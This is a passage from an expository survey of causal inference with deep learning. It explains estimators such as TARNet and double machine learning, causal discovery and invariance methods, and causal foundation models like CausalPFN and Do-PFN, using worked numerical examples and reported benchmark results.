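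TARNet (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2017) avoids this by giving the network two outputs, one for the outcome with treatment and one for the outcome without. The first layers are shared and turn S into learned features. Each recorded case trains only the output that matches whether it was treated. For a new case, the difference between the two outputs is the estimated effect of treatment for cases with the same S. DragonNet (Shi, Blei and Veitch, 2019) adds a third output that predicts from the shared features whether the case was treated. This pushes the shared layers to keep the information that influenced who was treated, which is the information needed to remove confounding.

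In the invented drug example, S is hypertension. The two outputs would learn each group's survival rates with and without the drug, and averaging the differences over the population would give the drug's effect.

Both networks estimate the adjustment formula, so Xia and colleagues list them among the methods for effects that satisfy the back-door criterion. The networks don't check whether S satisfies the criterion, and they still require overlap.

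### Double machine learning

Double machine learning also starts from an adjustment set, and uses networks only to remove its influence. In the notation of the running example, the standard version assumes that

Y = θX + f(Z) + noise,
X = m(Z) + noise,

where θ is the effect of X and the functions f and m can have any shape. *Disentangled Double Machine Learning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) is one of many recent papers that build on this model. The user supplies Z and the assumption that X has the same linear effect in every case. The procedure has three steps, which *Residual-on-Residual Regression as a Tool for Effect Estimation in Observational Data* (2026) traces to the econometrician Robinson:

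1. Train a network to predict Y from Z alone, and subtract its predictions from Y.
2. Train another to predict X from Z, and subtract its predictions from X.
3. Regress the remainder of Y on the remainder of X. The slope is the estimate of θ.

In the running example, the best prediction of X from Z is Z, which leaves the noise of X as the remainder. Since Y = X + 2Z + noise, the best prediction of Y from Z is 3Z, which leaves the noise of X plus the noise of Y. The two remainders have covariance 1 and the remainder of X has variance 1, so the slope is 1, the true effect. In the twin model from the previous section, where X has no effect, the remainders are independent noises and the slope is 0.

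Predicting X as well as Y makes the estimate less sensitive to the networks' errors. Suppose the analyst estimated only the contribution of Z to Y, and got 1.8Z instead of 2Z, an error of 10 percent. Subtracting this from Y leaves X + 0.2Z + noise. The slope of that on X is 1 + 0.2 · 1/2 = 1.1, so the estimate is off by 0.1. If she instead uses double machine learning and both networks are 10 percent too low, they predict 2.7Z for Y and 0.9Z for X. The remainder of Y is then the noise of X plus the noise of Y plus 0.3Z, and the remainder of X is the noise of X plus 0.1Z. The slope of the first on the second is (1 + 0.3 · 0.1)/(1 + 0.1²), or about 1.02. The errors now enter only as products of two small numbers, a property statisticians call orthogonality.

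Orthogonality does not protect against overfitting. A large network may partly memorize its training cases, which makes their remainders too small. Cross-fitting addresses this by splitting the records into several parts and computing the remainders for each part with networks trained on the others. In the simulations of *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025), combining orthogonality with cross-fitting gave the most reliable results. Cross-fitting alone helped little, and orthogonality alone was often unreliable.

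Assuming a constant effect can cause large errors. If the effect varies, the slope is a weighted average that gives more weight to groups in which treatment varies more. In the drug example, physicians treat 90 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other, so treatment varies equally in both and the slope is the correct −15 points. If they had treated half of the patients with hypertension, the drug's true average effect would be the same, but the slope would be between −2 and 0 points. Some versions of the method allow the effect to vary, and TARNet does not assume a constant effect.

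### Missing and reversed arrows

All of these methods take the graph as given, or at least the adjustment set that somebody derived from it. The running example shows what happens when it is wrong. Suppose X, Y and Z are all on record, and the analyst trains one network per equation on various graphs:

| Graph | Effect of X on Y | Fit to the records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | Perfect |
| Z → X missing | 1 | Misses the correlation of X and Z |
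| Z → Y missing | 2 | Squared error for Y rises from 1 to 3 |
| X → Y missing | 0 | Squared error for Y rises from 1 to 2 |
| Z → X reversed | 2 | Perfect |
| X → Y reversed | 0 | Perfect |

A missing arrow can leave the effect in question correct, and when it makes the effect wrong here, the fit also gets worse. The reversed arrows are worse because they give wrong effects with no loss of fit, so testing on held-out records would not reveal the mistake. When the arrow between Z and X is reversed, the network for Y is the same as in the correct model, x + 2z, but the analyst counts Z as one of the ways X affects Y and adds its contribution to the effect.

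An arrow missing from the causal graph can be hard to notice in a large model. Pawlowski and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits so that thicker strokes made a digit brighter, and trained one model with the arrow from thickness to brightness and one without it. They used both models to predict how certain digits would look with thicker strokes. Because they had written the program that produced the images, they could compare the predictions with the true counterfactuals. The average pixel error was 17.6 with the arrow and 31.8 without it.

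Yet the model without the arrow reconstructed the original images slightly better (an error of 4.26 against 4.43) and had the better overall fit, by about 166 units of log-likelihood. Anyone choosing between the two by overall fit would therefore have picked the wrong model. The missing arrow showed only in the prediction of brightness from thickness, where that model's log-likelihood was 0.9 units lower.

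Reversed arrows also do harm in larger tests. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) presents a method for dividing credit for an output among the inputs along causal paths, and includes experiments with deliberately damaged graphs. On one benchmark, the score was 79 with 25 percent of the arrows reversed, 62 with 50 percent and 51 with 75 percent. Adding false arrows did little damage. The proposed explanation is that a false arrow carries no signal, so the network learns to give it almost no weight.

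Someone who is sure of the order of the variables but unsure whether one affects another should usually include the arrow, because training can still set the effect to zero, whereas omitting the arrow rules the effect out. An arrow in the wrong direction, however, can lead to wrong answers. *Use What You Know* (2026) tests a network that takes the graph as an additional input. It finds that when the graph has the wrong direction and the data contain no evidence about it, the network's answer follows correctly from the false assumption but is wrong. *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (2026) likewise reports that wrong assumptions affect its causal method for generating medical images.

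Zapata Gonzalez concedes that in practice nobody can confirm that a graph is exactly correct. He argues for using one anyway because it makes the assumptions explicit. That is a good reason to draw the graph, but the reliability of the effects it yields still depends on whether its arrows are correct.

### Causality-informed neural networks

Another approach builds the graph into the layers of a single predictor. In *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) motivate this approach by criticizing existing attempts to make deep learning more interpretable and robust, such as explanation by sensitivity analysis. They call these attempts "ad-hoc and unprincipled" and argue that such methods do not address the basic problem of getting a network to learn causal relationships. Their version published in 2026, *Causality-Informed Neural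 Networks for Regularized Learning in Regression Problems*, makes the same argument but softens the wording to "largely ad-hoc and unprincipled".

Their method works as follows:

1. An algorithm proposes a causal graph from the records, and experts remove or add arrows.
2. Variables without causes in the graph become the network's inputs. Variables with both causes and effects become units in the middle, and variables without effects become outputs.
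3. Training minimizes the total error for the middle and output variables together, so the network has to predict all of them.
4. Users can add penalties for violating what they know about an effect, for example that house prices should not rise with the share of poorer residents.
5. Where the different training goals conflict, a further procedure removes the conflicting part of the adjustments.

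On five public datasets, including house prices, wine quality and crime rates, the method had a lower test error than every alternative tested. For Boston house prices, its mean squared error was 0.081, compared with 0.117 for an ordinary network and 0.101 for CASTLE, an earlier method that trains a network to learn a causal graph as a side task.

The complaint is fair about sensitivity analysis, which gives 2 for the predictor in the running example when the effect is 1. Turning a finished graph into a network by fixed rules is more systematic than many alternatives. But the complaint also applies to this method, because much of what happens before and after that step is ad hoc.

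The algorithm that proposes the graph needs a threshold for how strong a link must be to count as an arrow, and Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest prediction error. In the wine data, they reversed an arrow so that it ran from sulfur dioxide to quality, explaining that quality was the variable they wanted to predict. The choice of which variable to predict has no bearing on what causes what, but the new direction is surely right, since a taster's score cannot change what is in the bottle.

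The only evidence for the method is test error on records from the same source, which cannot reveal a reversed arrow and can be lower for a model that gets an effect wrong. The house-price results also have a simpler explanation, which is that the network gained more informative inputs. With the algorithm's original graph, the error was 0.187, much worse than an ordinary network's. The largest improvement came when experts deleted three arrows, which turned two variables, including the share of poorer residents, from quantities the network had to predict into inputs it could use. Those inputs would probably have lowered the error whether or not the deleted arrows were real.

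The design can also answer what-if questions wrongly, although Zhang and colleagues mention such questions as a benefit of causal reasoning. Suppose we give the network the correct graph for the running example, with Z as the input, X in the middle and Y as the output. The network predicts X as z and passes this prediction, along with Z itself, to the layers that predict Y. The best prediction of Y from Z is 3z. The last layers could compute this as the predicted X plus 2z, as three times the predicted X, or as 3z without using X. All three fit equally well because the predicted X always equals z. If a user then overwrites X to see how Y changes, the slope could be 1, 3 or 0. The method can still give the right effect for Z, which is an input. Getting the effect of X would require training the last layers on its recorded values, as is done when each equation has its own network.

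## Learning the causal structure from data

Nobody can draw the causal graph of several thousand genes by hand, so people hope an algorithm can learn it from data. Causal discovery searches a dataset for evidence of the graph's structure. Invariance methods compare data from several environments, such as hospitals or countries. Causal representation learning is for images and text, where the algorithm must first find the causal variables. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that none of these methods can infer causal effects from associations without an added assumption.

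### Causal discovery

One kind of algorithm tests which variables are independent of each other given the values of others. The best known, PC, starts with a line between every pair of variables and deletes a line if the pair is independent given some set of other variables. It then looks for cases where two variables both cause a third, and draws arrows from the causes to the effect. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank both stop a car from starting. Among all cars the two faults are unrelated, but among cars that won't start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. Given the algorithm's assumptions, this pattern appears only if the arrows run from the faults to the failure.

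Where no arrowheads meet in this way, PC often cannot determine the direction, so it usually returns a family of graphs that imply the same independences. When Z is recorded in the running example, every pair of variables is dependent whatever else one conditions on, so PC deletes no lines and orients none. All six orderings of the three variables fit the data equally well, but they give different effects, as the reversed arrows did in the previous section.

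PC also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only where the graph implies it, never because two influences cancel out. If the equation for Y were Y = X − 2Z + noise, X would still have an effect of 1 on Y, but their covariance would be 2 − 2 · 1 = 0. PC would delete the line between X and Y and conclude that both cause Z, which gets every arrow wrong. Exact cancellation is unlikely, but in a small dataset a near-cancellation looks the same. The standard version of PC also assumes that the records include all common causes. A related algorithm, FCI, drops this assumption but leaves more of the graph undecided.

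Score-based search scores each candidate graph on how well it fits the records, minus a penalty for each arrow. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds arrows until the score stops improving, then removes arrows until it stops improving again. The usual scores are equal for graphs that imply the same independences, so score-based search doesn't settle the directions either.

A third approach infers causal direction from asymmetries in the noise. Suppose X and a noise term each take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and Y = X + noise. Y scatters around X in the same way whatever the value of X, but the scatter of X depends on the value of Y. If Y is 2, X must be 1, but if Y is 0, X could be −1, 0 or 1. No equation of the form X = f(Y) + independent noise fits these records. An analyst who assumes additive noise and no hidden common cause can therefore conclude that X causes Y. But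 if the equations are linear and the noise is normal, as in the running example, the scatter is constant in both directions and the analyst cannot determine the causal direction this way.

In *Learning Causal Orderings for In-Context Tabular Prediction*, Xu, Mameche and Vreeken (2026) introduce TabOrder, a predictor that learns an order for the columns of a table and predicts each column only from earlier ones. They compared it with TabPFN, a widely used pretrained network for tables, on data where X affects Y and Y affects Z. TabPFN predicted Y well until they changed how Y affects Z, then failed, apparently because it had been using Z to predict Y. TabOrder used only X and stayed accurate. The theoretical case for the learned order assumes additive noise, faithfulness and no hidden common causes.

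The classic algorithms often do poorly in tests where the true graph is known. *DCD-PFN* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports F1 scores on simulated systems of 10 variables with mostly nonlinear equations. F1 combines the share of proposed links that are right with the share of true links found, and equals 1 for a perfect graph. PC scored 0.13 to 0.17, depending on the version, and GES scored 0.20. The paper's own pretrained network, a type covered in the next section, scored 0.43 and found 29 percent of the true links.

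A more realistic test uses the light tunnel, a computer-controlled box with a colored light source, two rotating polarizers, a camera and various sensors. Its builders know its causal graph from physics and experiments. *CausalArena* (2026) gave several algorithms data from this tunnel, including data from interventions. GIES, a version of GES that uses interventions, found 72 percent of the true arrows, but 58 percent of the arrows it proposed were wrong. Correcting its graph would take 71 changes, compared with 57 for a graph with no arrows. Such a graph is too unreliable for deciding whether one particular arrow is real.

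### Invariance across environments

Data from several environments contain information that a single dataset lacks. Suppose hospitals differ in their patients and practices, but the equation that produces the outcome Y from its direct causes is the same everywhere. If no hidden variable affects both Y and its direct causes, the relation between them in the data is also the same everywhere. But the relation between Y and other variables, such as symptoms, may vary.

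Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, turns this into a procedure. It tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to Y in all environments, and returns the features that all passing subsets have in common. Apart from statistical errors, these are all direct causes of Y. With enough variety among the environments, the procedure finds every direct cause. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues note in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) that in practice the result is often empty or contains very few of the causes.

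They give an example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. If the available patient groups differ only in the first cause, every subset that includes this cause passes the test. The procedure returns the first cause alone. This result is correct but incomplete, and a predictor based on it can be arbitrarily wrong for a new group in which the second cause has shifted.

Hidden common causes are a more serious problem. In the running example with Z hidden, suppose the noise in X has a variance of 3 in a second environment instead of 1. The slope of Y on X is then 1 + 2 · 1/4 = 1.5, compared with 2 in the first environment. The relation between X and Y is not invariant, so the procedure doesn't report X as a cause, although it is one. Similarly, Kostin and colleagues found that no subset passed the test on real data on 10 genes, which they attribute to unobserved variables.

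Someone who knows that only the noise in X differs between the two environments can still calculate the effect of X on Y. The variance of X rises from 2 to 4, and its covariance with Y rises from 4 to 6. Dividing the increase in covariance by the increase in variance gives 2/2 = 1, the true effect. But if the environments also differed in how strongly Z affects Y, the same calculation would give a wrong number with no sign of the error.

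Going through all subsets is impractical for a network with thousands of inputs, and pointless for pixels. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, instead trains a network to compute features whose relation to the outcome is the same everywhere. Let φ be the part of the network that computes features, w the final layer that turns them into a prediction, and R_e the average error in environment e. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, describe the objective in words. In symbols, it is to choose φ and w to

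minimize Σ R_e(w ∘ φ), summed over the training environments e,
subject to R_e(w ∘ φ) ≤ R_e(w′ ∘ φ) for every final layer w′ and every e.

The constraint requires a single final layer to be the best one in every environment. Suppose Y = X + noise and W = Y + noise, where W is a symptom. The noise in Y has variance 1, and the noise in W has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in another. The best prediction of Y gives W a weight of 1/2 in the first hospital and 1/5 in the second, so no final layer that uses both X and W is best in both. If φ passes on only X, a weight of 1 is best in both hospitals, so IRM discards the symptom.

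Solving this problem exactly is hard, so in practice the final layer is just multiplication by a number w, fixed at 1, and training minimizes

Σ [ R_e(φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w · φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ].

The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the output would not reduce the error in any environment. A related method, V-REx, penalizes differences in error between environments.

Like invariant causal prediction, IRM can discard only what varies among the training environments. If the noise in W were the same in both hospitals, IRM would keep W. Kostin and colleagues note that in the skin cancer example, IRM and V-REx give the same predictor as ordinary training on all the features.

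Training can also fail to find a solution that exists. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) tested whether methods could find the five causes of an infrared reading among 11 variables in the light tunnel. FAIR, a method based on neural networks, found none of them, possibly because it was difficult to optimize.

### Causal representation learning

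So far the causal variables have been columns in a table. A network's inputs may instead be chest X-rays or product reviews, which have no column for "heart size" or "tone", and changing a single pixel is rarely an intervention anyone cares about. Causal representation learning tries to recover the underlying variables and the graph connecting them.

Learning the causal structure from data is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose that two independent standard normal variables, A and B, determine an image. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent standard normal variables. A network that started from this second pair and converted it back to A and B before drawing the image would produce exactly the same distribution of images, so you couldn't tell from any number of images which pair is the real one.

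Interventions can. If someone changes the distribution of A alone, only one of the two variables changes in the correct description, but both change in the mixed one. This is why many current results require interventions on the hidden variables. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested one method from each of three families, with the following requirements:

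| Method | Data it needs | Other assumptions | What it should recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | A separate dataset for an intervention on each hidden variable | Linear equations with normal noise among the hidden variables; images without noise | The variables and their graph |
| Multiview | Several kinds of measurement that share some hidden variables | Each measurement determines the variables behind it | The shared variables, as a block |
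| CITRIS | Time series with a record of which variable someone intervened on at each step | No effects within a single time step | Each variable separately |

In all three cases, the guarantees leave harmless ambiguities such as the scale of a variable.

The light tunnel made a good test because the researchers set its five inputs themselves: the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two polarizers. They chose these inputs to meet each method's assumptions about the hidden variables, so the test concerned only the step from inputs to measurements. An ordinary network trained on the inputs' true values could recover all five from the images.

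All three methods failed. The contrastive method was given 60,000 images, including 10,000 per input taken under an intervention on that input. The correlation between the variables it recovered and the true ones averaged 0.29, and its graphs varied widely between runs. On images from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel, the correlation was 0.89, so noise in the real images is the likely cause. The multiview method recovered the colors but not the polarizer angles. CITRIS failed on both real and simulated data. For these two methods, Gamella and colleagues could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data.

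They also caution that only failure on the tunnel is informative, since a method that works there may still fail on something more complicated. Someone who trained her predictor on passively collected images lacks the interventions that these methods need. If she could intervene on each underlying variable, she could often measure the effects she wants directly.

### Causal features in new domains

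Around 2020, many researchers expected causal structure to improve prediction as well. If causal relations are stable, a predictor that uses only the causes of an outcome should lose less accuracy in a new place than one that uses all the available variables. Such an improvement would have given people a practical reason to learn causal structure and a way to check it.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 classification tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as regions or groups of people, so they could train models in some and test them in another. They sorted each task's features by hand, using published research. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They counted obesity as only "arguably causal", because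 diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained many kinds of models on each set of features, about 42,000 in all.

In all 16 tasks, models with all features had the highest accuracy both inside and outside the training domain, up to statistical error. Models with arguably causal features came second, and those with strictly causal features came last. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome. Their accuracy also fell at least as much in the new domain as that of models with all features, except in one task, where it fell less because they always predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks where some features were known effects of the outcome, adding these to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

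Methods designed to find causal structure did not help. IRM and similar methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only 1 of 6 tasks, and the PC algorithm in 4 of 14. PC also listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses the causal direction.

The strictly causal sets were small, with 4 of 25 features for diabetes and 5 of 7,491 for two intensive care tasks, and they probably omit many real causes. This explains some of the gap, but it can't explain why adding effects of the outcome helped.

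The usual reply, which Nastl and Hardt accept, is that the theory's guarantees don't cover such data. The theory assumes that the features include all direct causes of the outcome, and that the new domain differs from the old ones only through interventions on the features. Real domains can differ in other ways. Reddy and colleagues point out that US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, so the equation for the outcome itself changes from state to state.

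The theory also concerns the worst case over interventions of any size, and most shifts are milder. In the skin cancer example of Kostin and colleagues, suppose both causes and one of the symptoms shift by an amount t in a new group of patients. The mean squared errors are

- 1 with only the two causes,
- 1/3 + t²/9 with all four features,
- 1/2 with the causes and the symptom that did not shift.

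Using all the features beats using only the causes until t reaches about 2.4, or 1.2 standard deviations of the shifted symptom. The causes alone are never the best choice, since adding the stable symptom always helps. No amount of data from the old groups can show which symptom will be stable in the new one, but a few labeled cases from the new group can help. The number needed is roughly inversely proportional to the difference in error between the candidate predictors, and Kostin and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better.

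Another explanation, from Reddy and colleagues, is that hidden confounders differ between domains and the additional features partly stand in for them. In the running example, suppose Z is hidden and averages 1 in a new state instead of 0, and the records include V, which equals Z plus noise of variance 1 and has no effect on Y. In the new state, the ordinary predictor 2X has an error of 4, the predictor from X and V that was best at home has an error of about 2.8, and the predictor X, which has the correct causal effect, has an error of 9. Success in a new domain is therefore no evidence that a predictor would get the effect of an intervention right.

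On eight benchmark datasets, they found that the relation between features and outcome changes between domains. This fits their explanation, but changes in the outcome's own equation would produce the same result. Their accuracy figures largely agree with those of Nastl and Hardt. For XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, average accuracy in the new domain was 69.9 percent with causal features, 76.7 with arguably causal features and 77.0 with all features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8 percent) than with all features (73.3). IRM reached only 64.9 percent with all features, although these averages are over randomly chosen settings rather than tuned ones.

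Even work that favors causal features shows a similar pattern. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a network that uses only causal variables. After training on patients aged 75 or younger, the network predicted well for older patients, but a version that also used noncausal variables did better.

By contrast, the best recent evidence that causal knowledge can improve forecasts comes from *CAFE* (2026), which uses an approximate causal graph to guide the construction of new features without excluding any variables outright. In artificial shifts that left the causal mechanisms intact, its accuracy fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest correlation-based methods. On US census data, it kept 91 to 95 percent of its performance when moved to another state or a later year. In two of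 these three tests, a competing method did worse than using the raw features. Causal knowledge can evidently help when it serves as a guide and when the shifts resemble those in the theory.

### Why there is no general method

Deep learning researchers usually don't have to justify their assumptions. They don't need to prove that an architecture suits photographs, for example, because they can try it and measure the error on new photographs. A general method for learning causal structure would need a similar test, or assumptions that users could check on their own data.

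Users mostly can't check these assumptions because, as with a graph drawn by experts, data can sometimes refute them but not confirm them. More environments help only if they vary in the right ways. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) prove that invariant prediction works in new domains if the training domains together cover every combination of causal and spurious factors and other conditions hold. They add that nobody can verify such conditions with a limited number of domains.

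Prediction error can favor the wrong structure, so it is no substitute. Suppose the running example records Z and also a column W = Y + noise of variance 1, which is an effect of the outcome. Without W, the best predictor is x + 2z, which has an error of 1 and the correct slope of 1 for X. With W, the best predictor is (x + 2z + w)/2, which lowers the error to 0.5 but also gives X a slope of 0.5, half the true effect. Anyone who selects inputs by prediction error on held-out records will therefore include W.

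*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary* (Wan, Gorantla and colleagues, 2026) examined how causal structure relates to prediction on 3,450 simulated tasks with 40 to 1,000 features each. The Markov boundary of an outcome is the set of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Once these are known, all other features are redundant for predicting the outcome. Restricting the input to the true boundary reduced the typical error of an ordinary neural network by 24 percent and that of TabPFN by 12 percent.

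Boundaries estimated by discovery algorithms were much less useful. GES finished only 9 percent of the tasks with 80 features in the available time, and none with 100. With 200 features, boundaries from the Grow-Shrink algorithm improved TabPFN's predictions in only 37 percent of tasks. Wan and colleagues explain this partly by a difference in goals. Discovery algorithms are designed to recover the right graph and treat missing and superfluous features as equally bad, whereas a missing feature usually harms prediction much more than a superfluous one. Many sets of features other than the true boundary also predicted better than the full table, so good predictions don't identify the right graph.

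Even a perfectly recovered boundary would include the outcome's direct effects, such as W, and not only its causes. In the example above, a predictor trained on this boundary would give half the true effect of X.

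## Training networks on simulated causal models

Real datasets rarely show what an intervention would have done, so a network can't learn effects from them directly. In a simulation, researchers can intervene on any variable and record the result. Since 2025, several groups have trained networks on many simulated causal models, then used the networks to estimate effects in new datasets. These networks, called causal foundation models, are currently the most active attempt to give deep learning causal structure.

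### Prior-data fitted networks

A causal foundation model is a kind of prior-data fitted network (PFN), a design from 2022. Unlike an ordinary predictor, which learns from one dataset and then takes a single case as input, a PFN takes a whole dataset along with a new case and returns a probability distribution over that case's outcome. Its developers train it once, on datasets that a program generates at random. The program defines the prior, a probability distribution over the ways a dataset could have been generated. A user can then supply her own dataset, and the network makes predictions without further training.

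TabPFN, the pretrained network for tables from the previous section, is a PFN. It is trained on datasets simulated from random structural causal models, but its task is to predict further cases from the same passive source. Given enough records of X and Y from the running example, it would return an average of about 2x, like any other good predictor.

### The training loop

Causal foundation models have a different training task, which is to predict the result of an intervention. Stith and colleagues describe a loop with four steps:

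1. Draw a structural causal model at random from the prior, including its graph, its equations and its noise.
2. Generate a passive dataset D from this model, with a treatment X, an outcome Y and other features S.
3. Apply do(X = x) to the same model, and generate the outcome y of a new case with features s.
4. Show the network D, s and x, and adjust its weights so that it gives y a higher probability.

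The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, which can take datasets of different sizes as input. Training minimizes

E[ −log q(y | do(X = x), s, D) ],

where q is the probability that the network gives to y, and the average runs over everything the simulation draws at random.

This is still training by prediction error, but each training example now pairs a passive dataset with the result of an intervention. The best possible network returns

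p(y | do(X = x), s, D) = Σ P(m | D) · p(y | do(X = x), s, m),

where the sum runs over all causal models m in the prior. Each model's answer counts in proportion to P(m | D), the probability of that model given the data. This probability depends on how well the model fits the data and on how often the prior generates it. If several models fit equally well, only the prior distinguishes between them.

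In *Do-PFN*, Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on interventions matters. They trained one network to predict the results of interventions and another, on the same prior, to predict passive outcomes. Across six kinds of causal graph, the first network predicted the results of interventions significantly better. In a further test, where the treatment was independent of the other features, ordinary predictors did about as well, as expected, because there was no confounding to remove.

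### Do-PFN, CausalPFN and CausalFM

Two other groups published causal foundation models at about the same time as Do-PFN. *CausalPFN* (Balazadeh, Kamkari and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of the same name, and *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Ma, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) presents CausalFM. All three models focus on treatments that a case either gets or doesn't get.

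| | What it predicts | Causal models in its prior | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do-PFN | The distribution of the outcome under each treatment | A wide variety, including models with hidden confounders | 7.3 million |
| CausalPFN | The average outcome under each treatment, with its uncertainty | Only models in which the recorded features account for all confounding | 20 million |
| CausalFM | The difference between the outcomes with and without treatment | A separate prior and network for each of three settings | 2.7 million |

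CausalPFN's simulator assigns treatment at random, with a probability that depends only on the recorded features. This guarantees that CausalPFN's assumption holds in the simulated data. CausalFM has one network for this back-door setting, one for the front-door setting, in which the treatment affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate variable, and one for data with an instrument, which is a recorded variable that influences the treatment and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The user has to know which setting applies.

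An instrument alone doesn't make the effect identifiable, so the simulator for that setting also assumes that the hidden cause adds to the outcome without changing the treatment's effect. The usual way to estimate the effect is then to solve an integral equation. CausalFM's network instead learns to approximate the solution from examples, which helps when the formula is unknown or hard to compute.

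Newer models cover continuous treatments and sequences of treatments over time. Some return bounds on an effect that hidden confounding leaves open.

### How the prior settles what the data leave open

The running example shows why the prior matters. A third model, the "direct" model, has no hidden cause. In it, X has variance 2 and Y = 2X + noise, where the noise has variance 3. Y then has variance 11 and covariance 4 with X, so the direct model produces the same records as the original model and its twin. But the effect of X is 2 in the direct model, 1 in the original and 0 in the twin.

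A prior without hidden confounders, like the one used to train CausalPFN, can include the direct model but neither of the others. With enough records, a network trained on such a prior will return an effect of 2 with a very narrow interval, whichever of the three models produced the records.

Suppose that the prior generates the direct model half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. The network should then return all three possibilities, with an average effect of 2 · 1/2 + 1 · 1/4 + 0 · 1/4 = 1.25. This average is wrong under all three models. More records would not improve it, because records that fit all three equally well cannot change the models' weights.

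Theorems about CausalPFN and CausalFM make the point in general. As Stith and colleagues explain, CausalPFN proves that its estimate of an average outcome converges to the truth as the dataset grows if and only if that average is identifiable among the models in the prior. Ma and colleagues proved that, even when the user's own setting is identifiable, the network cannot recover the true effect from infinite data if the prior also contains models that produce the same records but violate the identifying assumptions. For example, a user whose records come from the direct model would get 1.25 instead of 2. The theorem excludes coincidences in which the errors cancel, as they would if the only alternatives were equally likely models with effects of 1 and 3.

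Robertson and colleagues included non-identifiable models in Do-PFN's prior so that the network would return a wide distribution when the data don't determine the effect. On simulated datasets with a hidden confounder, its distributions were wide and its intervals contained the true outcome about as often as they should. Where the effect was identifiable, its intervals were slightly too wide. *Use What You Know* gives a two-variable example in which T causes Y but the data fit the opposite direction equally well. A network trained on both directions returned an equal mixture of the two answers.

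For someone who can't rule out hidden confounding, a wide distribution is better than a narrow interval around 2. But its width also depends on the prior. Robertson and colleagues drew their test datasets with the same kinds of equations and noise as their training data, so the test could not show whether the intervals would remain reliable in a field where hidden confounders are stronger or more common. They say that Do-PFN depends critically on how well its prior captures real causal complexity. In the example, a user who reads only the average would get 1.25, with no sign that the effect might be 0.

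### Benchmark results

Stith and colleagues compared the three models on data based on a well-known study of a job training program. The participants and comparison groups are real, but a fitted model generates their outcomes, so the true effects are known and there is no hidden confounding. The table shows the error in the average effect as a percentage of the true effect, for two comparison groups.

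| Method | Larger group (CPS) | Smaller group (PSID) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 115 seconds |
| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate predictors for treated and untreated | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Inverse probability weighting | 15% | 8% | Not reported |

(Inverse probability weighting compares treated and untreated cases after weighting each by the inverse of the estimated probability of the treatment it got.)

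CausalPFN was competitive with carefully tuned conventional methods and about a hundred times faster. Do-PFN and CausalFM returned effects close to zero in both groups. One of the paper's three authors also worked on CausalPFN, and the benchmark was designed to satisfy CausalPFN's assumption. Ma and colleagues ran experiments that included a different simulation based on the same job training study, and CausalFM had the lowest average error of the three models, though by small margins. The ranking evidently depends on how the outcomes are simulated.

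Independent tests have been less favorable to CausalPFN. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) built simulations from the records of two groups of patients, making sure that the features included all confounders and that every kind of patient occurred both with and without treatment. In one scenario, cutting a muscle near the pancreas lowered the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. They generated 1,000 datasets of 200 patients each and counted how often each method's 95 percent interval contained the true effect.

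CausalPFN's interval contained the true effect 76 percent of the time, about as often as an interval for the raw difference between treated and untreated patients (77 percent). Intervals from a simple logistic regression adjustment contained it 94.5 percent of the time. CausalPFN's average error was 3.0 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for the raw difference and 0.5 for the regression, so CausalPFN removed only about half of the confounding. Its intervals were also too narrow. Even with the bias corrected, they would have contained the true effect only 85 percent of the time.

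Balazadeh and colleagues described CausalPFN's uncertainty estimates as calibrated. Stith and colleagues reply that it is unclear whether Mourao and colleagues ran the model's separate calibration step. That step might widen the intervals, but widening them would not remove the bias. *Unit-level aggregation breaks coverage in causal foundation models* (2026) identifies another problem, which arises when uncertainty about individual cases is combined into an interval for a group. If a network makes the same error for many similar cases, averaging does not cancel it.

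The bias may come from priors with too little confounding. Stith and colleagues cite Melnychuk and colleagues, who found this kind of bias in some causal foundation models and proposed a correction. The simulator in *Use What You Know*, which borrows its equations from leading predictive networks, also produced only small differences between associations and effects. When a network is trained on such data, treating an association as an effect adds little error.

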